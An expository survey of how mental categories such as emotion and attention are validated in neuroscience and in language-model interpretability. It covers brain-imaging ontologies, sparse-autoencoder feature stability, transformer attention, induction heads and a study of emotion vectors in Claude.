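Beam and colleagues chose six categories because the result was easy to interpret and did well on their measures, and they say that no number is optimal. Their study therefore can't settle whether emotion is a real division of the brain, but it suggests that memory and emotion have more similar associations in the imaging literature than their usual separation implies.

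They compared their six domains with two established frameworks. One was the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), in which experts working with the US National Institute of Mental Health divided brain function into six domains. The other was the DSM, the manual psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. On withheld articles, the new domains predicted an article's terms from its brain coordinates better than either framework did. The lead over RDoC was modest. In a version with nine domains, it was between 0.01 and 0.07 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new domains and, surprisingly, the DSM both sorted the literature into more distinct groups than RDoC did.

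Beam and colleagues chose each domain's terms partly for how well they predicted, so we would expect those domains to lead in prediction. Their method also assigns every structure to exactly one group, so it could not have discovered neural reuse. They acknowledge that this single assignment is a problem for widely active regions such as the insula.

### The reification objection

In *The reification objection to bottom-up cognitive ontology revision*, the philosophers McCaffrey and Machery (2016) raise an objection that would apply even to a method that allowed for reuse. They argue that Anderson's proposal is bound to treat abstract mathematical entities as real psychological ones. Dimension reduction always returns some patterns, which summarise the data whether or not they correspond to any process in the brain. Critics of intelligence testing had long made the same complaint about the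 general factor. Thomson's example shows that the worry is justified, because his 100 small processes produce a general factor that corresponds to none of them.

In *Reply to reviewers*, Anderson (2016) expects a reformed taxonomy to bring great insights, but not to match each part of the brain with a single function, because much of the brain's functional diversity is irreducible. On this view, a pattern can be useful without being the function of any one region. That lowers expectations for the new categories, but does not answer the objection that a pattern that summarises profiles well might be only a summary. Researchers need evidence from outside the analysis before they can treat the pattern as a process.

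The method also depended on existing vocabulary at several points. Beam and colleagues took their 1,683 terms from sources that included RDoC, the BrainMap database and the Cognitive Atlas, and the articles were written by researchers who had learned those terms. A process that nobody had named therefore had no term of its own. Beam and colleagues acknowledge that scientists tend to look for functions that psychologists have already described, and to treat them as stable things. The brain data did make some difference. When they repeated the analysis using only the terms, the domains were more like those of RDoC and the DSM.

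Using complete brain scans instead of articles removes the influence of the authors' wording, but the results still depend on the choice of tasks. In *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, Quah, Jo and colleagues used 84 activation maps from 19 studies with 6,192 participants. They fitted their models to 37 of the maps, selected to represent the RDoC domains evenly. This selection makes the test of RDoC fair, but it is less suitable for finding something RDoC omits, because perhaps no task in the set requires it.

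### What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do

Sparse autoencoders avoid much of this problem, because they learn from a model's activations on ordinary text, without a list of tasks or mental terms. They have their own assumptions, however, which are built into the quantity that training minimises. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give the simplest version. As before, x stands for the activations, and each feature has a strength f and a direction d. If x̂ is the autoencoder's rewritten version of x, training makes the following as small as possible, on average:

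|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term, the reconstruction error, penalises lost information. It is the squared distance between the real activations and the rewritten ones. The second term, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the features' strengths multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. Strengths can't be negative. Every direction d has a length of 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

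To see how the terms compete, suppose that x consists of one feature at strength a. The autoencoder has to choose f to minimise (a − f)² + λf, and the best choice is

f = a − λ/2

or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 is recorded as 2.5, and one of strength 0.4 is not recorded at all. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the copy worse.

A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty. It keeps only the k strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. Neither version rewards features for being meaningful. Researchers hope that the most concise description of the activations will also reflect how the model works.

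### Splitting, combining and absorbing

The researcher also chooses the dictionary size, the number of features available. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a feature that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger autoencoder it became three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. This is called feature splitting, and it resembles what happened to memory when Beam and colleagues asked for more groups.

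In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features each, on the same layer of GPT-2 and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones.

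Cosine similarity is 1 for two features with identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. When a feature from the larger autoencoder had a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller one, adding it to the smaller one usually improved the reconstruction, because it supplied missing information. Adding a feature with a closer match usually made the reconstruction worse, because the same information then appeared twice.

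Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggested that training had combined them. The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose that a model represents "blue" and "square" as directions b and s at right angles, and that both are present at strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A single "blue square" feature with direction (b + s)/√2 needs a strength of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ, and it reconstructs the activations equally well. With three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder may learn six features, while a larger one has room for all nine combinations, which the penalty favours.

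Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries therefore contain information that smaller ones lack, but their features are often less basic. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task.

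The same training pressure toward fewer active features also causes a less visible problem, feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. A feature may respond to words that begin with S but not to "short", because "short" has its own feature whose direction already includes the information about its first letter. The label "begins with S" would fit the texts that activate the feature, so reading them would not reveal the error. A researcher who used the feature to detect words beginning with S would miss some of them for no obvious reason.

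### Whether two training runs agree

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, so researchers can repeat it from a different start and compare the results. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that two autoencoders trained on the same model, Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the random start. They counted two features as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 45 degrees. A feature was stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. They also compared several kinds of autoencoder.

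| How the autoencoder limits active features | Features active per token | Variation reconstructed | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The simple penalty gave the most repeatable features and the worst reconstruction. Within TopK, allowing more active features improved reconstruction but made the features less repeatable. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

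In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper effect in a smaller model, Pythia-70m. Across three runs, 64 per cent of features were stable when 64 were active at a time, 56 per cent when 128 were, and only 3 per cent when 256 were. Most features in the 256 setting were rarely active, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent were stable. Both teams showed the text to every autoencoder in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think probably made the features easier to match.

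These figures also depend on the criterion for a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) includes a stricter criterion, which requires two features to agree both in what activates them and in the direction they contribute to the reconstruction.

Unstable features are less important on average. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, and the reconstruction still worsened much less than when they switched off stable ones. Automatic labels mentioned fragments of words in 39 per cent of cases for unstable features and 11 per cent for stable ones.

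Together, however, these features occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. The autoencoders divided that region differently each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 invented features, 20 of which they confined to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing in another run. This is the rotation problem from factor analysis, in which the data determine the plane but not the axes. For such features, the region may be a better unit than any single direction in it.

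Agreement between runs is like a test's reliability, and a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. If the sparsity penalty favours "blue square" over separate features for "blue" and "square" in every run, all the autoencoders will learn the same combined feature.

### Tests from outside the analysis

A clustering program set to make 22 groups will make 22, and an autoencoder with 16,384 features will return 16,384 directions. Neither result is evidence that the brain or the model has that many parts, because that evidence has to come from a result the method doesn't guarantee.

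One such test is to run the method on a system where there is nothing to find. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity when they did not correct for the number of places they had tested. For a control named after the fish, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Few of the features were stable, compared with a large share in the trained model. Yet the random model's features could get high scores for their automatic labels. A convincing label is therefore not enough to show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned, but stability does at least distinguish the trained model from the random one.

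Makelov and colleagues instead compared autoencoders with features built from known concepts. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had identified what the model keeps track of in this task, namely the two names and their order. For each value they calculated a direction, for example

u(Mary) = average activation when the answer is Mary − average activation over all sentences

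Makelov and colleagues then checked whether an autoencoder's features could replace the real activations, whether editing the features changed the model's answer as intended, and whether the features' labels matched their effects. With some autoencoders trained on sentences from the task, they could edit the names about as effectively as with the directions built from known concepts. The autoencoders also tended to split what seemed to be a single concept into many features. These checks are a strong test because they measure effects on the model, but they require researchers to know the relevant concepts already. The choice of concepts also mattered a great deal, so people's categories are part of the standard here too.

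Researchers can test whether features are useful without having a list of the true ones. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering language models, and autoencoder features did much worse than LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that autoencoders can match that LoRA result if researchers choose the labels differently. Poor labelling was therefore at least partly responsible for the earlier result, since a badly labelled feature will steer the model toward something other than what its label describes. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) improves steering by combining features that represent similar things, which makes sense if training has spread one concept across several features.

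Neuroscientists can rarely intervene on a category in this way, so they depend more on predicting withheld data. In *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models*, Quah, Pirzada and colleagues ask whether categories derived from individual people's scans capture the organisation of both brain activity and behaviour more accurately than RDoC does. Including behaviour helps because a category could predict scans well merely by reflecting which tasks people did in the scanner.

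## Attention: evidence from computational models

Another way to test a mental category is to write down a computation that would produce the behaviour it covers. The category probably corresponds to a mechanism if one computation produces all of that behaviour, but it may be only a shared name if different parts of the behaviour need different computations. Neuroscientists have done a great deal of this work on attention.

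In 1890 William James wrote that everyone knows what attention is. He described it as the mind taking hold of one of several possible objects or trains of thought, and withdrawing from others to deal with that one properly. *No one knows what attention is* (Hommel, Chapman and colleagues, 2019) lists what textbooks now call attention: picking out one event for further processing, ignoring misleading information, searching a scene for a target, combining an object's features, doing several tasks at once, putting one goal ahead of another, staying alert for something that may never happen, and even processing irrelevant information involuntarily. The best-known computational accounts deal with a small part of this list, mainly how people select among the things they see.

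### Biased competition

Psychologists often pictured attention as a mental spotlight that enhances whatever it falls on. *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention* (Desimone and Duncan, 1995) proposed an account without a spotlight. It starts from the fact that a neuron in the visual cortex responds only to things in one patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. Receptive fields are about 0.2 degrees across in the first visual area and about 25 degrees across in parts of the inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects. When several objects fall inside a large receptive field, the neuron's response becomes ambiguous. For example, one red object might produce the same response as two yellow ones.

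Objects compete for a neuron's response, and both the stimulus and the task bias the outcome. Objects that are new, bright or unlike their surroundings have an advantage. So do objects that match the attentional template, a short-term description of what the person is looking for. Neurons that respond to the winning object stay active, while the responses to its rivals fall.

In 1985 Jeffrey Moran and Desimone recorded neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, while monkeys judged a target and ignored a distractor. When both were inside a neuron's receptive field, the target largely determined the response, as if the field had shrunk around it. When one was outside, attention made no difference, as expected if the two no longer competed for that neuron. In a later experiment, monkeys saw a picture and then had to look at the same picture when it reappeared beside another. Neurons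 in the inferior temporal cortex at first responded to the picture that excited them most, whether or not it was the target. Within 200 milliseconds, their response dropped if that picture was the distractor. The monkeys moved their eyes about 100 milliseconds later.

The account also explains why a target is hard to find among similar objects. Each of them gets part of the advantage the template gives the target. The account fits some effects of brain damage too. After an injury to one side of the brain, patients may fail to shave half of their face or copy half of a drawing. The problem often gets worse when something else appears on the unaffected side, which suggests that objects on the neglected side have become weaker competitors.

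Some results fit less well. In 1993 Brad Motter found effects of attention with only one stimulus in the receptive field, and a cue to the target's location was almost as likely to weaken the response as to strengthen it. Desimone and Duncan suggest that the many distractors in his displays increased the competition. Still, Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone's *Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4* describes it as a consistent observation that attention has its greatest effect when several stimuli share a receptive field.

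Desimone and Duncan concluded that attention is "an emergent property of many neural mechanisms" that resolve competition. But they treated the attentional template as an aspect of working memory, so their account explains attention partly in terms of working memory, which is also a disputed category.

### Divisive normalisation

Biased competition does not predict how large an effect should be. Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, supplied an equation. They built on a model from the early 1990s, in which the brain divides each neuron's response by the activity of a large pool of other neurons. That model explained why adding a second pattern can weaken a neuron's response to the first. With attention included, the response is

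R = A × E / (S + σ)

where E is how strongly the stimulus would excite the neuron by itself. A, the attention field, is 1 for most neurons and higher for those that respond to the attended place or feature. S is the average of A × E over the pool, and σ is a constant that sets how strong a stimulus must be before responses level off. In the full model, responses below a threshold count as zero.

Suppose the pool has two equal groups of neurons, one for upward and one for downward motion. Each stimulus gives its own group a drive of 10 and the other group none. Let σ be 1, and let attention double A for the attended group. The upward group then responds as follows.

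| Stimuli present | Attention elsewhere | Attention to upward motion | Attention to downward motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward only | 10 / (5 + 1) = 1.67 | 20 / (10 + 1) = 1.82 | |
| Upward and downward | 10 / (10 + 1) = 0.91 | 20 / (15 + 1) = 1.25 | 10 / (15 + 1) = 0.63 |

Attending to a single stimulus raises the response by only 9 per cent, but shifting attention from one of two stimuli to the other doubles it. The theory of biased competition describes this pattern in words.

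The equation also reconciled two experiments on V4 that seemed to conflict. One found that attention worked like an increase in contrast, with little effect on stimuli that were already strong. The other found substantial increases even at the highest contrasts. Reynolds and Heeger pointed out that the first experiment had used smaller stimuli relative to the receptive fields, and suggested that its monkeys had also spread their attention more widely. If c is the contrast and γ is the gain from attention, then, apart from a constant multiplier, the two cases are approximately

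small stimulus, wide attention: r = γc / (γc + σ)

large stimulus, narrow attention: r = γc / (γc + βc + σ)

where β is the strength of suppression from the unattended surroundings. Take σ = 10 and β = 0.9, and let attention raise γ from 1 to 2. At 5 per cent contrast, attention raises the response by 50 per cent in the first case and 59 per cent in the second. At full contrast, the increases are 5 per cent and 33 per cent.

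This explanation came after the fact. Reynolds and Heeger had adjusted the model to resemble the data, and nobody had measured how widely the monkeys spread their attention. Better evidence came in 2010, when Katrin Herrmann and colleagues varied stimulus size and the spread of attention in human volunteers and found the predicted change from one pattern to the other.

In a rival model, from Lee and Maunsell (2009), *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, attention changes only the normalisation terms, which weight the inputs, and not the inputs themselves. In one simulation, the effect of attention was about six times as large with two competing stimuli as with one. Both models produce this difference, so it can't be used to choose between them.

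Both models also take attention, A, as an input. They describe how a neuron's response depends on A, but not how the brain sets A. Renaming A "gain" would not change any of their predictions.

### Attention as a cause

In *There is no such thing as attention* (2011), the psychologist Britt Anderson (not Michael Anderson, who wrote *After Phrenology*) suggests a similar test, which is to delete the word "attention" from an explanation and see whether anything is lost. He thinks psychologists have reified attention. They write that it speeds up responses, when all they did was show people a cue and record faster responses. He repeats in *Stop Paying Attention to Attention* (2021) that this habit makes them think they have an explanation when they don't.

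One of his examples comes from his own work. He and a colleague had recorded monkey neurons that fired more when a target appeared at a likely moment, and he had described this as an effect of "temporal attention". But they had manipulated only the delay before the target and how well the cue predicted it. He could have described the same result as "an effect of prior probability on firing rates", without bringing in attention.

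Hommel and colleagues add that some researchers use "attention" to mean the brain's limited capacity, while others use it to mean whatever copes with that limit. Hommel and colleagues also argue that attempts to separate attention from neighbouring categories have failed. For more than four decades, neuroscientists have debated whether the posterior parietal cortex serves attention or intention. Damage there often causes people to neglect one side of space, which suggests attention, but neurons there also respond differently to the same stimulus depending on the planned movement. In behavioural experiments, people see more accurately at the place they are about to look at or reach for. They are also better at spotting an object of unusual size when preparing to grasp something, and an object in an unusual place when preparing to point.

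Hommel and colleagues would rather start from mechanisms that biologists understand and see what those explain. Their main example is the tectum, in the midbrain. An animal fleeing two predators can safely average its two escape directions, but an animal approaching two pieces of food would pass between them if it did the same, so a circuit for approach has to suppress one response in favour of the other. Lampreys, whose ancestors diverged from ours about 550 million years ago, have circuits for both escape and approach. The human version of the tectum, the superior colliculus, helps to control where people look and what they attend to without moving their eyes. This gives James's "withdrawal" a mechanism that evolved to control movement. Hommel and colleagues recommend dropping "attention" as the name of a system and studying the various processes that select.

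The philosopher Wayne Wu keeps the word "attention" but gives up the same claim. His *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis* (2025) treats attention as something to be explained, not as an explanation of anything else. At the Vision Sciences Society's *Attention* symposium (2024), he argued that experiments on attention share James's conception of it. Whether a cue indicates where a target will appear or which remembered item to recall, people select something in order to respond to it. Buehler objects in *Seeing Circles* that cognitive science allows that people can select something for a task without attending to it. If they can, the shared method does not define attention.

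Others think the word needs no strict definition. In *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously*, Kristjánsson and Chetverikov (2025) point to the field's steady progress with a loose concept and warn that insisting on a single definition can mislead researchers. But a loose concept can hide other explanations. The vision scientist Ruth Rosenholtz, who banned the word in her laboratory for a year, argued at the Vision Sciences Society symposium that some methods for studying attention may have measured the limits of peripheral vision instead.

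Wu and Britt Anderson disagree about the value of the concept of attention, but both deny that attention is a cause. The evidence supports them on that point. In *Common and distinct neural mechanisms of attention*, Xia, Chen and colleagues report that the superior colliculus and the parietal cortex play distinct causal roles even within the visual attention that a stimulus attracts. "Attention" can therefore remain a useful name for a kind of behaviour without naming a mechanism.

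### From translation to the transformer

Machine learning researchers gave the name "attention" to a mechanism they developed for translation. Early neural translation systems compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, and they did badly on long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio built a network that kept a separate list for each source word. Before producing each translated word, the network scored the source words for relevance, converted the scores into weights that added up to 1, and took a weighted average of the lists. The researchers called the scoring part an alignment model, because the weights roughly showed which source words matched each translated word. When the network translated "European Economic Area" into French, the largest weights ran backwards through the phrase, because French reverses the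 word order. Bahdanau later recalled that he had been thinking of how a pupil's gaze moves between two texts, and that Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the drafting.

In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues made this operation the centre of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. It now related the tokens of a single text to one another:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

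The network multiplies each token's activations by three learned tables of numbers to get a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are these lists stacked in rows, and d is the length of each query and key. QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in one token's query and the other's key. Softmax turns the scores s into weights:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

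If the query for "she" in the text "Mary said she" is (1, 1, 1, 1), then d is 4 and √d is 2.

| Token | Key | Score | Score / 2 | exp | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (4, 0) |
| said | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 4) |
| she | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (2, 2) |

The output for "she" is the weighted average of the values, about (3.2, 0.8), so it contains mostly information from "Mary". Without the division by √d, the weight on "Mary" would be 0.87. Scores tend to grow with d, and very large scores put nearly all the weight on one token, which makes the network hard to train.

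### How far the comparison with people goes

Softmax has the same general form as divisive normalisation, because it divides each term by a total. Raising one token's score lowers the weight of every other token, so the tokens compete. The query resembles a template because it favours whatever matches it. But dividing by a total is a very common way to turn scores into shares, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the two operations serve the same function.

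The word "attention" suited the translation system better than it suits the transformer. The translation system had one set of weights for each word it produced, a little like a translator's gaze. A transformer calculates separate weights for every token in every attention head, and the heads in a layer (eight in the 2017 model) work at the same time. One head may put most of its weight on "Mary" while another puts most on "said". The model as a whole therefore doesn't have to withdraw from some things to deal with others, as James's definition of attention requires.

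Capacity is also limited differently in people and transformers. People identify two briefly shown objects less accurately than one. A transformer scores every token, however many there are, but longer texts take more computation because doubling the length quadruples the number of pairs to compare. A single head is somewhat like a crowded receptive field, since averaging over many tokens blurs them together, but other heads can take different averages.

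People can decide what to attend to, and experimenters rely on this when they give instructions. An instruction in a prompt can change a model's later queries, and so its attention weights, but the standard design has no separate component that sets goals and directs attention. That alone doesn't distinguish models from people, because Desimone and Duncan's account has no central controller either. The closest parallel to the tectum's approach circuit comes after the last layer, when the program has to pick one token and discard the alternatives, a step engineers don't call attention.

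### Reading the weights

The name "attention" encouraged people to read the weights as a record of which inputs were important to a model's output. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested this on text classifiers built with an older type of network. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each example, whereas a trained model has to use the same procedure to compute its weights for every example. In their own tests, the original weights carried useful information on some tasks.

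The dispute showed that weights can be a clue but are not an explanation by themselves. One reason is that the formula multiplies each weight by a value, so if the value for "Mary" were (0, 0), a weight of 0.67 would contribute nothing. In 2020 Goro Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar case in the language model BERT, which put large weights on punctuation-like separator tokens whose values were small. Ablation is a better test of whether a head matters.

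### Induction heads

Some researchers name individual attention heads after their observed behavior. The best-known example is the induction head, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2021. If a text contains "seven cup" and "seven" appears again later, an induction head puts its attention weight on "cup", the token that followed "seven" the first time, and makes the model more likely to predict "cup" next.

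When a text contains "seven cup" and later repeats "seven", a model can use two attention heads in different layers to predict "cup". The earlier head copies information about each token into the activations of the next token, so the activations for "cup" record that "seven" came before it. In the later layer, the query from the second "seven" matches the key for "cup". Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) tested heads for this behaviour using random tokens repeated in the same order, so that the model couldn't rely on phrases it learned in training. A head qualified if it put its attention weight on the token that came next last time and raised that token's probability.

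Olsson and colleagues also argued that these heads produce much of in-context learning, which they defined as better prediction later in a text than earlier. They studied 34 models. In those with at least two layers, induction heads appeared early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. Models with one layer, which can't combine heads in this way, did not show the improvement. When the design was changed so that induction heads could form more easily, the improvement happened earlier. In small models, ablating the heads removed much of the in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

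The evidence for the copying behaviour is much stronger than the evidence for this wider role. In 2024 Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova ablated a small share of heads with high induction scores in two larger models, and performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32 per cent. But in 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with heads whose outputs represent the task itself, such as "give the opposite of this word". Across 12 models, learning a task from a few examples depended mainly on the second group, especially in the larger models. Many heads in that group had started out as induction heads and changed during training, so a label given at one stage could be wrong later.

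Function-based names can also be too narrow. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who found the name-copying heads in GPT-2, called some other heads "negative name movers" because they made the model less likely to repeat a name. In 2023 Callum McDougall and colleagues examined one of these heads on ordinary text. It lowered the probability of many kinds of token, not just names, if the token had appeared before and earlier layers already favoured it. They called this behaviour "copy suppression" and found that it accounted for about 77 per cent of the head's effect. The earlier name was too narrow because it was based on the sentences Wang and colleagues had used, in which the model had to predict a name.

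In 2025 Sheridan Feucht and colleagues divided induction heads into those that copy text token by token and those that copy the meanings of whole words. When they ablated the token-copying heads, models began to paraphrase passages they should have repeated exactly. The original test for induction used random sequences of tokens, which have no meaning to paraphrase, so it could not have revealed the second kind of copying.

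## Emotion: where the kinds of evidence disagree

"Fear" can refer to a behavior such as freezing, a bodily response such as a racing heart, or a feeling. These usually occur together, so one word is enough in everyday speech. In the laboratory, one sometimes occurs without another, and neuroscientists disagree about which to call fear. Lesion studies, brain scans and animal experiments each measure different parts of this combination, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results.

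### Three accounts of fear

According to basic emotion theory, people share with other mammals a small set of inherited emotions, such as fear, anger, sadness, happiness and disgust, each with its own brain circuit. *Towards a constructionist approach to emotions* sets out two predictions of this view. The part of the brain responsible for fear should become more active whenever someone is afraid (consistency), and fear should have a pattern of activity that no other emotion shares (specificity).

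The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks that emotions have no such circuits. *Using the theory of constructed emotion* (Dreisbach, 2022) explains her view that the brain produces an emotion by interpreting signals from the body in light of past experience and the present situation. Emotions are built on core affect, a general state that varies in valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (from sleepy to activated). Fear is a category that people apply to some of these states, and instances of it vary widely. People asked to define fear mention a pounding heart, trembling, screaming or freezing, yet someone afraid to open a letter may show none of these signs. On this view, even two instances of fear in the same person can involve different brain activity.

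The theory is hard to test because failure to find a common pattern counts as support for it. Dreisbach, who argues for the theory, admits a related problem. If a mood and a way of thinking are the same state, whenever a good mood doesn't change how people think, a defender can reply that they weren't really in a good mood.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux accepts that mammals inherit such circuits but denies that they are circuits for fear. He had spent decades studying rats that hear a tone just before an electric shock and later freeze at the tone alone. This learning depends on the amygdala, and researchers called it "fear conditioning". From 2012 LeDoux argued that the name was a mistake. The experiments show how a rat detects and responds to a threat but not what it feels, and people can react physically to a threatening picture shown too briefly for them to notice. He proposed the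 terms "survival circuits" and "threat conditioning", keeping "fear" for the conscious feeling. The distinction matters in medicine because a drug that stops rats from freezing might make anxious patients avoid fewer things without making them feel better.

Dreisbach sees little point in new words, because people experience an emotion differently from a thought, and that experience is worth studying under its ordinary name even if the brain does not separate the two.

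### What the brain evidence shows

The best evidence for inherited circuits comes from animals. *Specific and segregated changes to the functional connectome* reports that even severe damage to the cortex leaves animals' emotional behaviour intact, and that electrically stimulating different sites deep in the brain produces different emotional behaviours. These findings are hard to explain without specialised circuits for behaviour. LeDoux's objection still applies, because none of this work measured feelings.

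Early imaging studies seemed to extend the result to people. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* describes two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The first covered 55 studies and linked fear to the amygdala, sadness to the cingulate cortex, and both joy and disgust to the basal ganglia. The second covered 106 studies and also linked fear to the amygdala, but linked anger to part of the frontal cortex.

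In 2012 Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues asked a stricter question, whether any region responded to only one emotion. They pooled studies from 1990 to 2007 on anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. *The embodied brain* reports that every region active for one of these emotions was also active for at least one other. The earlier meta-analyses could still be right that fear tends to activate the amygdala, but the reverse inference, from an active amygdala to fear, fails. A defender of basic emotions can also point out that a scanner averages over many thousands of neurons, so it could miss separate circuits side by side in a small structure.

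Whole patterns of activity are more informative than single regions. In *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, Tor Wager and colleagues pooled 148 studies and trained a program to identify which of five emotions a study concerned. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. This is compatible with Lindquist's result. Suppose that region A is active in 80 per cent of fear studies and 40 per cent of anger studies, that region B is the reverse, and that the two vary independently. Neither region is specific to an emotion, but A is active without B in 48 per cent of fear studies (0.8 × 0.6) and only 8 per cent of anger studies (0.4 × 0.2), so this combination is six times as common in fear studies.

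Barrett can accept this too, because a pattern that distinguishes fear from anger on average need not occur in any particular instance of fear. Similarly, the average number of children per family need not be the number in any actual family.

The clearest evidence that the brain's response to threat is separate from the feeling of fear comes from patients with damage to the amygdala. A rare disease had destroyed both of patient S.M.'s amygdalae. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues took her to a shop that sold snakes and spiders, walked her through a haunted house and showed her frightening films. She reported hardly any fear. Two years later they had S.M. and two similar patients breathe air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation, and all three panicked. People can therefore feel intense fear without an amygdala, as we would expect from LeDoux's account.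 However, S.M.'s calm in the haunted house suggests that the amygdala normally plays a large part in producing fear.

Each line of evidence answers its own question.

| Question | Main evidence | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain circuits produce certain emotional behaviours? | Stimulation in animals | Yes |
| Does any region serve only one emotion? | Lindquist's meta-analysis | None found |
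| Does activity across the brain distinguish emotions? | Pattern classifiers | Often, on average |
| Does feeling fear require the amygdala? | Patients with amygdala damage | Not always |

Basic emotion theory is strongest on the first question, Barrett's theory on the second, and LeDoux's on the fourth. The three theories still conflict on some facts, such as whether the circuits that make an animal freeze also produce a feeling. But much of the dispute is over which of these findings should decide what "fear" means.

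### How Anthropic looked for emotions in Claude

Language models also produce emotional language, and in April 2026 Anthropic published a study of what underlies it in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. Each story followed a character who felt the emotion, but the instructions banned the word itself and its direct synonyms, because otherwise the method might have found only a detector for the word.

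The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion they calculated a direction, which they call an emotion vector:

v(desperate) = average activation over the "desperate" stories − average activation over all the emotions

They also removed from each vector the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral dialogues, because these probably reflected style or format more than emotion.

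The vectors responded to more than vocabulary. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol. The messages were identical except for the dose, which was either 1,000 milligrams or a dangerous 8,000. In the model's later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose even though the user expressed no fear, so it was evidently tracking the danger of the situation.

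### Preferences

To find out whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

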